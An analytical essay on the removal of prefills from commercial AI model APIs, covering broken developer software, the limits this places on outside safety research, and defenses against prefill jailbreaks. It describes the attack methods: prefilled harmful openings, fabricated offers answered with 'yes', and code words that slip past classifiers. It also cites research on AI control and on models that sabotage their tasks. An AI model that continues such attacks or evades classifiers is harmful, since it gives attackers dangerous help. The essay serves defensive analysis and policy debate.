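Developers also used to get JSON by forcing the model to call a tool, since a tool's inputs are structured data, but Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 reject forced calls too. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, says that forced calls made these models skip their reasoning and write their working in the tool's inputs instead. An organization with its own encryption keys therefore has to ask Fable 5.1 for the format it wants and check the result.

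### Openings, voices and unfinished replies

A developer who wanted a summary without an introduction could prefill "Here is the requested summary:" and receive only what followed. Anthropic now recommends telling the model to respond directly and deleting any introduction it still writes. Unlike the prefill, the instruction can occasionally fail. If, hypothetically, it failed once in 500 requests, a company that sent 50,000 requests would have 100 introductions to remove. Removing them is easy when the program receives the full reply before showing it, but harder when the customer sees the words as the model writes them.

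For role-play, Anthropic recommended starting the reply with the character's name in brackets. In its example, a user shows a muddy shoe to "Sherlock Holmes" after 50 turns of conversation. In the first version, Claude begins its answer "As an AI assistant" and breaks character. In the second, the developer prefills "[Sherlock Holmes]", and Claude stays in character and deduces that the owner is a doctor from Whitechapel. The second version also uses instructions that assign the role, so the difference is not due to the tag alone.

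A schema can require a field called "speech", but it can't make the speech sound like Holmes. Developers can still describe the character in the system prompt and supply sample answers as earlier assistant turns, which Anthropic's API continues to accept. Anthropic also suggested preparing the model for common situations by listing the expected responses. These methods probably work for most characters, especially as newer models follow instructions better. But the model can fail to follow a reminder, whereas the tag was already part of the reply.

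Developers who cannot prefill a model's answer, which means writing its opening words, also cannot guarantee that the model will use exact wording. Suppose a company wants every answer to a complaint to open with a sentence its lawyers have approved. Its software can print the sentence and ask the model to write the rest, but the model may repeat the sentence or begin with a different greeting. One developer released a tool that converts each prefill into an instruction to start with those exact words. This saves rewriting old code, but the model still generates the words itself and could change them.

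Losing prefills most affects developers who need a model to continue an unfinished reply. Given the prefill "The capital of France is", a model would supply "Paris". If the developer instead quotes those words in a user message and asks the model to continue, it may answer "The capital of France is Paris", so the joined text repeats the opening. In the forum thread started by cormierjohn, a Databricks employee recommends this substitute but calls it imperfect. A program can look for repeated words where the two texts join, but it can't easily detect a change of tone or a repeated point.

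Anthropic also suggests retrying the whole request. At Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens, regenerating a 20,000-token reply costs a dollar, and the customer has to wait for it. A retry also produces a different reply, which is a problem if someone has already read or approved the first part.

Without prefills, developers also can't give the model the good part of a reply and have it regenerate the rest. The O'Reilly article mentions a technique that relies on this ability, called speculative rejection. A program starts many replies, scores them partway through, and finishes only the promising ones, which takes less compute than completing them all and choosing the best.

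### Software that broke by accident

Some software broke even though its developers never meant to use a prefill. An agent, a program in which a model works through a task by calling tools, builds each request from what has happened so far. If the last item is a message from the model, the request ends in an assistant turn, and newer Claude models reject it.

jcbjoe, in *Tool calls fail on Claude 4.6 models*, reported the problem in Pipecat, an open-source framework for building voice agents. The suggested workaround was to add a blank message to the end of the request, which the developers of LiveKit, a similar framework, had also chosen. A user of the forum software Discourse had the same error after moving a bot from Claude 4.5 to 4.6, according to *Discourse AI*.

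Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) announces a more general fix. Agno, another agent framework, now detects models that reject prefills and adds a user message whenever a request would otherwise end with an assistant message. The added message is "continue" by default, but developers can change it.

In *Bug*, people who used Claude through Antigravity, Google's coding tool, described sessions that ran for several minutes and then failed. One lost 130 prepaid credits and got no usable output, and another lost 500. The first user suspected that Antigravity had left an incomplete assistant message at the end of the record. Another participant found that typing "continue" after a long response helped. In a later post, a user complained that the problem had lasted at least three months.

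We can't tell from a handful of complaints how many applications failed. The fixes in shared frameworks suggest that the problem affected more than a few careless developers. But one framework update can repair many applications, so much of the disruption was temporary.

The fixes have side effects. When a framework inserts "continue", it adds an instruction to the context that the user never gave, and a model that had finished its work may keep going. cormierjohn's software instead deletes the final assistant message before sending the request, which works when the message was there by accident. But if a program relied on that message to shape the output, the request succeeds and the output comes back in the wrong form, without an error. The Databricks employee therefore advised logging every deletion. He also suggested sending requests that need prefills straight to Anthropic, but Anthropic's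 API rejects them on Opus 4.7, the model in cormierjohn's example.

### The cost of a history that only grows

An agent's history grows quickly. In an example from Anthropic's *Context editing*, a model reading files to write a report has used nearly 100,000 tokens after about 50 exchanges. Much of that text is no longer needed and can distract the model. Developers therefore prune, summarize and correct the history as the agent works. On models with preserved thinking, editing an earlier message makes the API reject the request or drop the model's later reasoning.

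| What the developer wants to do | Anthropic's supported method | What still costs the model its later reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove old tool results | The server clears the oldest results, by default when the context passes 100,000 tokens, and keeps the three most recent | Deleting one misleading turn from the middle |
| Shorten the conversation | Claude writes a summary on the server, following the developer's instructions if there are any | Putting the developer's own summary in front of recent turns |
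| Correct a false statement | The developer adds a message with the correction | Rewriting the statement itself |

Clearing by rule suits an agent that has read 50 files and needs only the last few. A developer can protect the results of particular tools, and the server leaves a note where it removed something. The method is less suited to removing a single bad result. If an agent reads an outdated manual at step 12 and a developer notices at step 30, the rule may not remove the manual for a long time. The developer can add a warning that the manual is out of date, but the manual and everything the model concluded from it stay in the context. The experiments on long conversations found that models often do worse with such corrections than with a clean record.

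Summaries are less of a problem. A developer can replace the entire history with a summary, and the request succeeds because no old reasoning remains to check. Anthropic recommends this and says it performs about as well as more elaborate methods for most work. A developer who wants to keep the last few turns word for word, along with the reasoning behind them, needs Anthropic's own summarizer, because the reasoning in those turns fails the check if the developer's software writes the summary, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*. Any summary can lose details, and Anthropic warns that summarizing works less well when a task depends on exact recall of early details or on tracking many values.

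Dropping the model's reasoning lets a developer edit the context freely, but it can make the model perform worse. This happened to Claude when a bug in Anthropic's own software discarded old reasoning on every turn instead of only once. Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its current course, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Dropping the reasoning after a single edit should cause milder problems of the same kind. Anthropic warns that dropping reasoning blocks can make the model write many more tokens, and advises developers to treat it as a stopgap.

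Frequent editing was already expensive before the rule on preserved thinking. Anthropic saves its processing of the start of recent requests, but it must reprocess everything after any change. On Fable 5.1, a million tokens of input cost $10, or 25 cents if Anthropic can reuse its earlier work. Rereading an unchanged history of 100,000 tokens costs 2.5 cents, while rereading it after a change to the first message costs at least a dollar. Many developers therefore already had good reason to add to the record instead of rewriting it, and they lose little under the new rule. Developers who would gladly pay the dollar to remove a serious mistake lose more.

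Developers also become dependent on Anthropic. Several of the supported methods are still in beta and use features specific to its API. A developer whose agent also runs on other companies' models may need one way of managing history for Claude and another for the others.

### What outside researchers can no longer test

Safety researchers use prefills and edited transcripts to put a model in situations that it would rarely reach on its own. Suppose a model sabotages its task once in 10,000 runs. To see what it does next in 100 such cases, a researcher would need about a million runs. If the researcher writes the sabotage into the model's turn, 100 runs are enough. Wang and colleagues list several kinds of research that often depend on this method, including jailbreak testing, alignment testing, and AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

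In one type of test, researchers write misbehavior into the assistant's earlier turns and check whether the model continues it or stops. This requires only complete invented turns, which outsiders can still send to Claude. A partial prefill tests whether a model will stop when it is already partway through a harmful sentence. Qi and colleagues used partial prefills to show that safety training had changed little beyond the first few tokens of a reply.

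Outside researchers can't run that test on new Claude models through the public API, although Anthropic used partial prefills in its own audits of Opus 4.6. The public therefore can't check the company's published account of its model's behavior by repeating the measurement. An outsider who gets an error also learns nothing about how vulnerable the model is, as with Llama-3.1-8B in Do's tests.

Prefill test results matter even if attackers can't use prefills. Other jailbreaks also work by getting a model past its opening refusal, and a prefill lets researchers measure with little effort how much resistance remains after that point. The results would also matter if someone stole the model's parameters and ran it without the API. Researchers can study the general weakness in open-weight models, but this can't show them how well a particular commercial model resists such attacks.

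Preserved thinking also complicates tests with edited transcripts. A researcher might change one action in a real record of an agent's work and ask the model to continue. The API rejects or drops the reasoning in every later turn, so the model continues without its reasons for much of what it did. The reasoning just before the changed action passes the check, but it explains the original action and may reveal the edit. Researchers can avoid this mismatch by removing all the reasoning, but that makes the test less like real use. Even where the API allows the edits, models sometimes detect them, which makes the results harder to interpret.

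How much outsiders lose depends on whether providers make exceptions for them. Anthropic already treats customers differently, offering Mythos 5.1 only to those it has approved. The O'Reilly article proposes a separate, more advanced API for developers who need greater control, and a provider could limit such an API to vetted researchers. Those researchers could then repeat the company's tests, but the company would still decide who could run them.

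## Can a model be made safe while its context stays editable?

Providers reject prefills because a model tends to continue whatever text is already in its turn. If a model could stop a harmful reply regardless of who started it, providers could allow developers to use prefills again. Researchers have tried retraining models to do this, checking replies as the model writes them, and relying on the model to notice text it did not write. In tests, mostly on small open-weight models, retraining and checking have sharply reduced the success of prefilling attacks. But one retrained model remained highly vulnerable to prefills, and some checks block many harmless requests.

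### Training a model to turn back

In 2024, Qi and colleagues proposed training models on examples that contain a harmful request, the first part of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. They had traced shallow alignment partly to a lack of examples in which a reply starts badly and then recovers. This would train the model to refuse from the middle of a reply, which is where it starts after a prefill.

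*Any-Depth Alignment* tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained on such examples. When its turn already contained 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the model refused 47 to 61% of requests, depending on the test set, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3%. The test shows how a model behaves once something has led it deep into an answer. A prefill that long would be an odd attack, since whoever writes it already has the harmful text.

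Further training easily undid the protection. After 50 steps of training on harmless instructions, the model's refusal rate under a 100-token prefill fell from 90% to 10%. A company that adapts such a model to its own product could therefore accidentally remove the protection.

Recovery examples can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, gave retrained models 50 harmless requests that sound dangerous, from the XSTest test set. Llama 3 8B normally answered 98% of them, but only 26% after recovery training. Gemma-2-9B still answered all of them after the training, which had lowered the average success rate of six jailbreaks only from 47.5% to 39.6%.

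Coalson and Hong's own method addresses a different weakness. In many models, refusal depends heavily on a single direction in the network's internal activity, and jailbreaks work partly by suppressing it. Let h be the list of numbers that describes the activity at one token, and let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Removing the direction gives

h′ = h − (h · r) r

Suppose the model's activity were just two numbers, h = (3, 4), and the refusal direction were r = (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves (0, 4), so a model that refuses only when the first number is high will comply. Coalson and Hong find the direction, remove it, and train the model to refuse anyway, which forces it to rely on something else, such as the second number. They then find the new direction, remove both, and train again, repeating the process for ten rounds. They call the result "fail-closed", after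 safety systems that default to denial when a part fails.

Across five models, this training lowered the average success rate of the six jailbreaks, all of which work through the user's message, from about 28% to 1.6%. In a separate test, Coalson and Hong prefilled the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeing answer. The training lowered this attack's average success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%, and to at most 5.5% on three of the models. But Llama 3 8B still gave harmful answers to between 83.5% and 87.5% of requests, which accounts for about 17 of the remaining 21.7 percentage points.

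The same Llama 3 model resisted jailbreaks in the user's message better than the other four models, with an average attack success rate of 0.5%. Its training may explain why it resisted these jailbreaks better than prefills, since the training gives the model more ways to begin a refusal but no practice at refusing after a harmful start. But this doesn't explain why three other models trained the same way resisted prefills well. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training on prefills themselves.

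Each training update with the method takes about twice the computation of ordinary fine-tuning. The method caused fewer wrong refusals than recovery training on most models, though the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that Gemma-2-9B answered fell from 100% to 76%. The training data included 200 other requests from XSTest, so the models may do worse on harmless requests that are less like their training data.

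Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained models to respond in the same way whether or not someone had added a prefill. In the variant that worked, the model first answers a harmful request without a prefill, usually by refusing. Training then teaches it to give that same answer after the prefill. The researchers measured how much compliance the prefill adds:

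prefill attack rate = P(comply | request, prefill) − P(comply | request)

After training, this rate was 0.0% on average for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B. A rate of zero means that the prefill made no difference, so a model that complied with 5% of harmful requests both with and without a prefill would also score zero. The method can't correct this kind of compliance because it trains the model to match its own answer without a prefill.

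Three other variants trained the model to match its internal activity instead of its answers, and all three failed. They compare activity on the text the two versions share, which here is the request. The model processes the request before it reaches the prefill, so there was probably no difference for the training to remove.

The researchers trained and tested the successful variant on openings they had generated in the same way, and an attacker may find a kind of opening that their method didn't produce. The result also covers only harmful requests. A model that learns to answer as if the prefill were absent might also ignore a developer's opening brace or half-finished paragraph, and a score of zero on this measure would not reveal that problem.

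### Checking the request

Another approach is to accept that the model may continue a harmful reply and use a separate check to stop it, one the attacker can't tamper with. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a model to summarize its intended answer in its reasoning and compare the summary with safety policies before replying. This helps with disguised requests, because the answer often reveals a purpose that the request hides. But the model writes the check into its own turn, so someone who can edit that turn could presumably skip the check or supply a favorable verdict, much as Struppek and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b.

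A prefill comes after the user's request and can't change how the model processed that request, so it can't affect a check that uses only the request. Kwon's probe is a check of this kind. In the main test, it flagged every harmful request and none of the ordinary harmless ones.

This immunity covers only attacks on the reply, and an attacker who can also reword the request may get past the check. The probe's average score was 0.97 for harmful requests phrased like those in its training data, but 0.49 for harmful requests phrased differently. It also flagged 12% of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as one about how to kill (stop) a Python process. When Kwon trained it on a wider range of harmful requests, it caught more of them, but it also flagged 64% of the alarming-sounding harmless requests.

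A check that reads only the latest message would also miss Microsoft's false-offer attack, in which that message is a harmless "yes". Reading the earlier turns would show what the user is agreeing to, but an attacker who can edit the history can write those turns too.

### Checking the reply as it grows

*Any-Depth Alignment* uses the tokens that open an assistant turn, because a model's refusals normally begin there. At regular intervals, the software makes a temporary copy of the unfinished reply, adds those tokens and lets the model generate up to 20 more tokens. If the continuation is a refusal, the software stops the real reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and lets the reply continue. A faster version skips the trial continuation and applies a small classifier to the model's internal activity at the inserted tokens.

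When Gemma-2-9B's turn already contained 500 tokens of a harmful answer, trial continuations stopped 79 to 94% of replies, and the classifier stopped at least 99.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of requests after a 100-token prefill. Trial continuations raised its refusals to over 95%, even with a 500-token prefill. Each classifier check takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the reply's length, while a separate guard model takes nearly half a second to read 10,000 tokens. Some harmful text can still reach the user between checks.

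Researchers disagree about how many harmless requests this method blocks. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that the classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of XSTest's harmless requests on Gemma-2-9B. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) reports very different results on newer models.

| Model | Refused with no defense | With the *Any-Depth Alignment* classifier | With J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% | 8.4% | 7.6% |
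| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0% | 60.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0% | 40.8% | 6.4% |

These figures include the model's own refusals, while the 0.4% includes only what the classifier flagged, but this difference explains little of the gap on Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. Yang and colleagues were also promoting a rival method and had to set up the classifier for these models themselves. Even so, an operator could not rely on the 0.4% without testing its own model.

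Their method, J-Anchor, tries to keep the model's tendency to refuse from fading. In their measurements, a prefill weakened both the internal signal of harm and the signal of refusal. The refusal signal sank to the level of a harmless request by the end of the prefill, while the harm signal stayed detectable. J-Anchor therefore records both signals just before the prefill begins, as scores that show how far they lie above the average for harmless requests. If they are high enough, it sets a target:

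target refusal score = ρ × the larger of the two recorded scores

Here ρ is a strength setting, which the researchers set to 2 or 3 depending on the model. If the recorded scores are 2 for refusal and 3 for harm, and ρ is 2, the target is 6. If the refusal score drops to 1 partway through the prefill, J-Anchor adds 5 to it before the model continues. It can raise the score again if it drops while the model is writing.

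On the three models in the table, short prefills succeeded on 54 to 89% of requests without a defense and on at most 3.8% with J-Anchor. J-Anchor reduced the success rate of 500-token prefills from at least 83% to at most 2.5%. On a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, long prefills still succeeded 11.5% of the time with the defense. Scores on mathematics problems stayed close to normal.

These rates come from one reply per request for each type of prefill, whereas Struppek and colleagues let their attacker try 115 openings. J-Anchor also does nothing when the recorded scores are low, so an attacker who disguises the request well enough could keep it from activating. On Gemma 4, pushing the model's activity in random directions stopped the attack almost as well as restoring refusal did, so the method's success on that model, at least, does not confirm the explanation behind it.

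### Separate classifiers

*Any-Depth Alignment* also tested two publicly available classifiers that screen requests and replies. On 500-token prefills, they caught between 91% and 99.6% of the harmful replies. One, Meta's Llama Guard 4, also flagged 13% of the questions in MMLU, a standard exam-style test of general knowledge.

Anthropic's classifiers block far less by mistake. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the company's researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe how attackers got past an earlier version, which judged requests and replies separately. Some scattered pieces of a harmful question through computer code. Others had the model answer in code words, such as calling chemicals food flavorings, so that the reply looked innocent by itself. The new classifier reads the reply together with the request and checks it in batches of tokens as the model writes.

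To limit the computing this requires, a lightweight probe of the model's internal activity screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing. On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the earlier version. Some of the exchanges it flagged were presumably harmful, so its rate of mistakes is lower still. The earlier version increased the computing needed by 23%, while the new one appears to add about 1%, based on Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

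They also paid people to attack the system for over 1,700 hours in total. Nobody found a method that got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Expert attackers outside this program had found such methods against a previous two-stage version, though with considerable effort and automated tools.

The published totals combine all kinds of attack and don't give a success rate for prefills, so the public evidence that these classifiers withstand prefills is indirect. In principle they should do well, because a prefill works by skipping the model's opening refusal, and a classifier that reads the whole exchange doesn't depend on that refusal. A prefill could still help an attacker by starting the answer in a code that the model would not have adopted on its own. Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers also look only for material on chemical, biological,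 radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not block a phone scam.

### Recognizing text the model did not write

A model could also treat a suspicious passage in its own turn as someone else's work and refuse to build on it. Wang and colleagues distinguished two abilities this would require. Detection is correctly saying, when asked, that it did not write the text. Resistance is returning to what it would otherwise have said, whether or not it mentions the edit.

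In the preference tests, the inserted text argued against a model's stable choice between harmless options, such as indie and blockbuster games. Of 22 models that accepted such insertions, eight had enough stable preferences to study. Claude Opus 4.5 often showed only one of the two abilities.

| Text inserted in Claude Opus 4.5's turn | Detected the edit but followed it | Resisted the edit without detecting it |
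|---|---|---|
| The start of an answer | 28% | 12% |
| Invented reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| A complete earlier answer | 4% | 28% |

Across all the models, detecting an edit and resisting it were almost unrelated. Claude models were more likely to detect an edit written in an unfamiliar style, but style had little consistent effect on whether they resisted, which they did mainly when the text contradicted their preferences. A model has to resist an edit to stop a jailbreak, so detecting edits well is weak evidence of safety. Opus 4.5 also disowned 88% of transcripts in which the assistant's earlier turns described misaligned actions, but it was answering a direct question, and the researchers had no comparable transcripts of its own misbehavior to test whether it would wrongly disown those too.

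Resistance to edits is a nuisance for people who edit honestly. Opus 4.5 went back to its own preference in 48.6% of cases with invented reasoning, though all of those edits were harmless. A novelist who changes a character's taste in games wants the new taste to last. If the traveler planning a trip to Portugal could rewrite turn 4 to say the family is going by train, a model that distrusted the edit might bring back the rental car. Models rarely resisted edits that agreed with what they would have said anyway, but people seldom need to make those edits.

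Making models more suspicious has other drawbacks. When Wang and colleagues warned models that someone might have inserted text, the models detected and resisted more edits, but they also more often denied writing replies that were entirely their own. Even without that warning, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work on a set of programming tasks. Attackers can also make their edits harder to detect by imitating the model's style, so an honest user's correction, written in their own words, would be easier to detect than a careful attacker's edit.

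Safeguards should also judge text by whether it is harmful, not by who wrote it. Weapon instructions are dangerous even if the model wrote them itself after an ordinary jailbreak, but a user who corrects the details of a train journey in the model's reply does no harm. Training and checks that respond to harmful content can leave such edits alone.

### Compared with rejecting prefills

An API that rejects prefills blocks all of them, whatever the subject or model, with almost no computation. The alternatives rely on distinguishing harmful replies from harmless ones, so they miss some attacks and block some legitimate requests, but they could let most legitimate prefills through. Some also stop attacks that rejecting prefills cannot, such as jailbreaks in the user's message. On Gemma-2-9B, the *Any-Depth Alignment* classifier lowered the success rate of four such jailbreaks from over 50% to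 2%.

| Defense | Prefills | Jailbreaks in the user's message | Main cost | If someone runs an open-weight model themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API rule against prefills | Stops all of them | No effect | Honest prefills fail too | They can remove the rule |
| Training on harmful starts or for more robust refusal | Strong on some models, weak on others | Fail-closed training stops most | More wrong refusals on some models | It comes with the model, but retraining can undo it |
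| Checks on internal activity | Stop nearly all in tests on small models | *Any-Depth Alignment* stops most | Wrong refusals vary widely by model | They can switch the check off |
| Separate classifiers | Public ones catch over 90% | Anthropic's stop most on the subjects they cover | Extra computing and some wrong refusals | They can leave the classifier out |
| Distrust of inserted text | Partial, with resistance measured mainly on harmless edits | No effect | Honest edits fail too | It comes with the model, but retraining could change it |

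None of these studies tested its defense against a fabricated offer of help followed by "yes", which the API rule also allows. A classifier that reads the full exchange could catch a harmful answer, whatever led to it. Training on prefills may not help much, because after a fabricated turn the model starts a new reply instead of continuing a prefilled one.

For open-weight models, training is the only protection that comes with every copy. It can also make refusals harder to remove. When Coalson and Hong canceled the main refusal direction in the ordinary Llama 3 8B, the model answered 92.5% of harmful requests, averaged over two ways of finding that direction. After fail-closed training, that average fell to 8.5%. But prefills still succeeded more than 83% of the time on the fail-closed model, so anyone running it at home could get past its refusals by typing the start of the reply, which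 is easier than canceling the refusal direction.

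## Is the protection worth what it costs?

In early 2025, Evan Hubinger, who heads a team at Anthropic that looks for mistakes in the company's approach to safety, asked readers of the forum LessWrong what the company should do differently. Sanders, of OpenAI, replied in *evhub's Shortform* that it should disable prefills, which started an unusually clear argument about them.

Another participant disagreed. This critic thought that other measures with the same drawbacks would make models more resistant to jailbreaks, and that AI companies generally shouldn't put such resistance ahead of other concerns, except to prepare for future problems. The critic thought disabling prefills would be poor preparation for those problems. The critic also leaned toward letting the public use models not trained to refuse, alongside the ordinary ones. The critic's main worry was that companies might then feel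 obliged to do the same with far more powerful models.

In a follow-up comment, apparently the same person accepted that a responsible company would need strong protection once its models could help more with biological weapons. They also expected that removing prefills would reduce direct harm now but increase risk in the long run. They didn't explain how, but one possibility is that the removal hampers outside researchers who use prefills to study dangerous behavior.

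The reply saying that Anthropic trusted its classifiers to withstand prefills was probably written after Anthropic announced the classifiers on February 3, 2025, because it begins "I can say now". Abhinav Pola, the programmer who tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 100 false exchanges, doubted that a public challenge to break the safeguards could justify allowing prefills. He wrote that the challenge seemed to let testers fill in only one turn, while real attackers typically fill in hundreds.

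About a year after the exchange, Anthropic stopped accepting partial replies, the feature Sanders mainly had in mind. Its API still accepts complete messages, such as Pola's hundreds of turns. Sanders welcomed the change, but it doesn't show who was right, since a company can drop a feature for many reasons.

### What closing one route adds

An attacker who knows several ways to jailbreak a model will usually use the quickest, so blocking it slows the attacker only by the extra time the next quickest takes.

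As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a prefill takes 5 minutes to set up and that half of the remaining would-be attackers give up for every 30 minutes an attack requires.

| Quickest route still open | Attackers out of 1,000 who persist |
|---|---|
| A prefill that takes 5 minutes | 891 |
| Another jailbreak that takes 6 minutes | 871 |
| Another jailbreak that takes 4 hours | 4 |

If a 6-minute jailbreak remains, disabling prefills stops 20 attackers. If the next jailbreak takes 4 hours, it stops 887.

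A provider that judges each repair separately might reject two that are worth making together. Suppose attackers need 6 minutes to jailbreak a model with a prefill and 5 minutes with another method. Disabling prefills adds nothing until the provider fixes the other method. Fixing only the other method adds one minute, because attackers switch to prefills, but doing both could add hours.

### How long jailbreaks take in practice

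The UK government's AI Security Institute attacks models in cooperation with the companies that make them and records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Such a jailbreak works on a range of harmful requests and produces answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that the experts found one for every system they tested.

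The times vary greatly. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's attack team, broke them down further in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025).

| Comparison | Quicker to jailbreak | Slower to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes, with an attack already public | Over 7 hours, with a new attack |
| One model, by type of harm | About 10 minutes for other harms | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
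| Recent models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Davies calls time a rough measure. A beginner would need far longer than these experts to invent an attack, but could copy a published one quickly.

The institute doesn't report how prefills affect its jailbreak times, so its figures can only set limits on how much time a ban might add. If the ten-minute jailbreak for harms outside biology works without a prefill, and a prefill would cut it to five minutes, disabling prefills would add five minutes. For biological misuse, it could add nearly five hours.

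That larger gain depends on prefills bypassing whatever makes the other attacks slow. If classifiers catch the harmful answer however it begins, a prefill would not produce it in five minutes, and disabling prefills gains little. A ban should therefore help most with a model that resists ordinary jailbreaks but not prefills, like the version of Llama 3 8B that Coalson and Hong retrained.

Strong protection now seems to extend beyond biology. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then the newest ChatGPT. In 2025, Davies gave a figure of ten minutes for harms outside biology, though the models and requests may differ too much for a direct comparison. If getting hacking help now takes hours by other methods, a prefill that works in five minutes would be a serious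 weakness there too.

The hours experts spend on a jailbreak can overstate its difficulty if software makes most of the attempts. In another test that The New York Times describes, the team used a custom algorithm to send a model thousands of automated prompts until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. Limiting the number of requests or banning suspicious accounts would slow that attack more than banning prefills would.

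Providers also can't count on smarter models to make such restrictions unnecessary. In a UK AI Security Institute comparison, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Davies attributes most of the improvement in resistance to deliberate investment by companies, including separate classifiers and additional training. He also expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defenses improve, so the method of attack that is slowest today may become faster.

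### What attackers can do with a downloaded model

Struppek and colleagues showed that attackers can use prefills to get past the refusals of most large open-weight models. A restriction on a commercial model therefore prevents harm only to the extent that the model can give help that the best open-weight model can't.

Harm prevented = attackers stopped × (chance of success with the restricted model − chance with the best open-weight model)

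Suppose a restriction turns away 100 people who would each have a 3% chance of carrying out a crime with the model's help. If an open-weight model would give them the same 3% chance, the restriction prevents no crimes. This is probably roughly true of phone scams, which require little expertise. If the open-weight model would give them a 0.1% chance, the restriction prevents about three crimes.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by four to eight months. The four-month figure comes from an index of tests in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The eight-month figure is an upper bound, based on tests of how long a task a model can complete. To explain the difference, the institute suggests that developers of open models may tune them more for popular tests, or that these models may struggle more with long tasks. An attacker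 who needs help with a long technical project would then face the larger lag.

Even a lag of a few months could justify a permanent restriction, because it recurs with every new model. If providers protect each model until open models catch up, attackers are always limited to what the best models could do several months earlier. In the institute's tests up to late 2025, the length of hacking task that models could complete doubled roughly every eight months. At that pace, a model eight months behind can handle tasks half as long. If progress were faster, the same lag would matter more.

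The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use new abilities first and governments can prepare. The delay is worth less if defenders do nothing with it, and it protects nobody if someone can jailbreak the restricted model another way in ten minutes. Anyone defending a restriction therefore has to answer both the open-weight objection and the separate objection about other jailbreaks.

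The objection is weaker for casual attackers. Running the largest open-weight models takes expensive hardware or a rented server, and companies that host these models can reject prefills. Someone who gives up after half an hour may never get past these obstacles, but a well-funded group will. The restriction is therefore better at deterring impulsive misuse than at stopping the people most capable of a complicated attack.

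### Who pays and who gains

People who use models honestly bear nearly all of the inconvenience. A writer can't cut one line from a character's speech, and a developer has to rewrite working code. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, the developer ProAndMax complained that Anthropic had given no warning period and that replacing prefills scattered through a large program was slow. Older Claude models still accepted prefills, but developers had to replace them to use the new one.

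Most of the people who benefit from restricted editing are non-customers whom a criminal would otherwise have defrauded, hacked or poisoned. They never learn that a restriction protected them, and they have no say in which features a provider offers. Customers have some influence because they can take their money elsewhere. A provider that listened only to its customers would therefore probably allow more editing than is good for society as a whole.

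The cost of rewriting software is easier to estimate than the ban's benefit. Suppose 100,000 developers each spend three hours replacing prefills, and their time is worth $60 an hour. That is a one-time cost of $18 million. If a society is willing to spend $9 million to prevent one death, the ban has to prevent two deaths to cover this cost. It has to prevent more to make up for continuing losses, such as having to regenerate replies and research that outsiders can no longer do.

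In a 2025 post in his *Shortform*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the models of the time would cause around 50,000 expected deaths a year if they had no safeguards. If a ban on prefills provided a thousandth of the safeguards' protection, it would prevent 50 deaths a year and easily justify the developers' work, but it would prevent none if attackers switched to an equally quick jailbreak. Greenblatt's figure is a rough guess about all safeguards together, so it shows that a small contribution could be valuable but doesn't show whether a ban on prefills makes one.

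The forum critic suggested that a company's benefits to the world should exceed its costs by enough that it could, for example, buy insurance against the harm it might do. This standard would make companies count harm to outsiders. An insurer would want to know how much a ban on prefills lowers the expected claims. It might charge nothing extra for allowing prefills on a weak model, but a great deal for allowing them on a model that could help with a biological weapon.

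One company's ban on prefills may do little if a rival offers an equally capable model without the ban. In a separate proposal about keeping out bad actors, Sanders imagined ten providers of advanced AI, nine with strong controls. In that case, people who want to train harmful AI would use the tenth. Similarly, the only company to ban prefills loses customers who value control, while outsiders gain little until the other companies follow.

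### Designs between a ban and free editing

A provider doesn't have to choose between banning edits and allowing all of them. Parts of several compromises already exist.

| Design | What exists now | What is only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Label edited text as the user's | Users and developers can quote the text in a user message | An edit button that marks changed passages for the model |
| Have a classifier check the conversation after an edit | Classifiers that read a reply in its full context | An edit button in chat products that relies on them |
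| Accept only prefills that set a format | Structured outputs, mainly for JSON | A wider list of approved openings |
| Give verified customers more control | Approval for access to some powerful models | Approval for access to prefills |
| Restrict only the most capable models | Prefills on some older Claude models | A rule that depends on a model's abilities |

Labels would suit the person planning a trip to Portugal, who wants the model to know that the family is traveling by train but doesn't care who said so. Marking a passage might also save models from having to guess who wrote it. In tests by Wang and colleagues, such guessing led some models to disown their own writing.

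A label protects against jailbreaks only if the model acts on it. Pola's informal test with pasted transcripts is encouraging, but Ye and colleagues found that style can outweigh role markers. Developers would probably need to train models to act on the labels and then test whether a labeled false offer of help still works.

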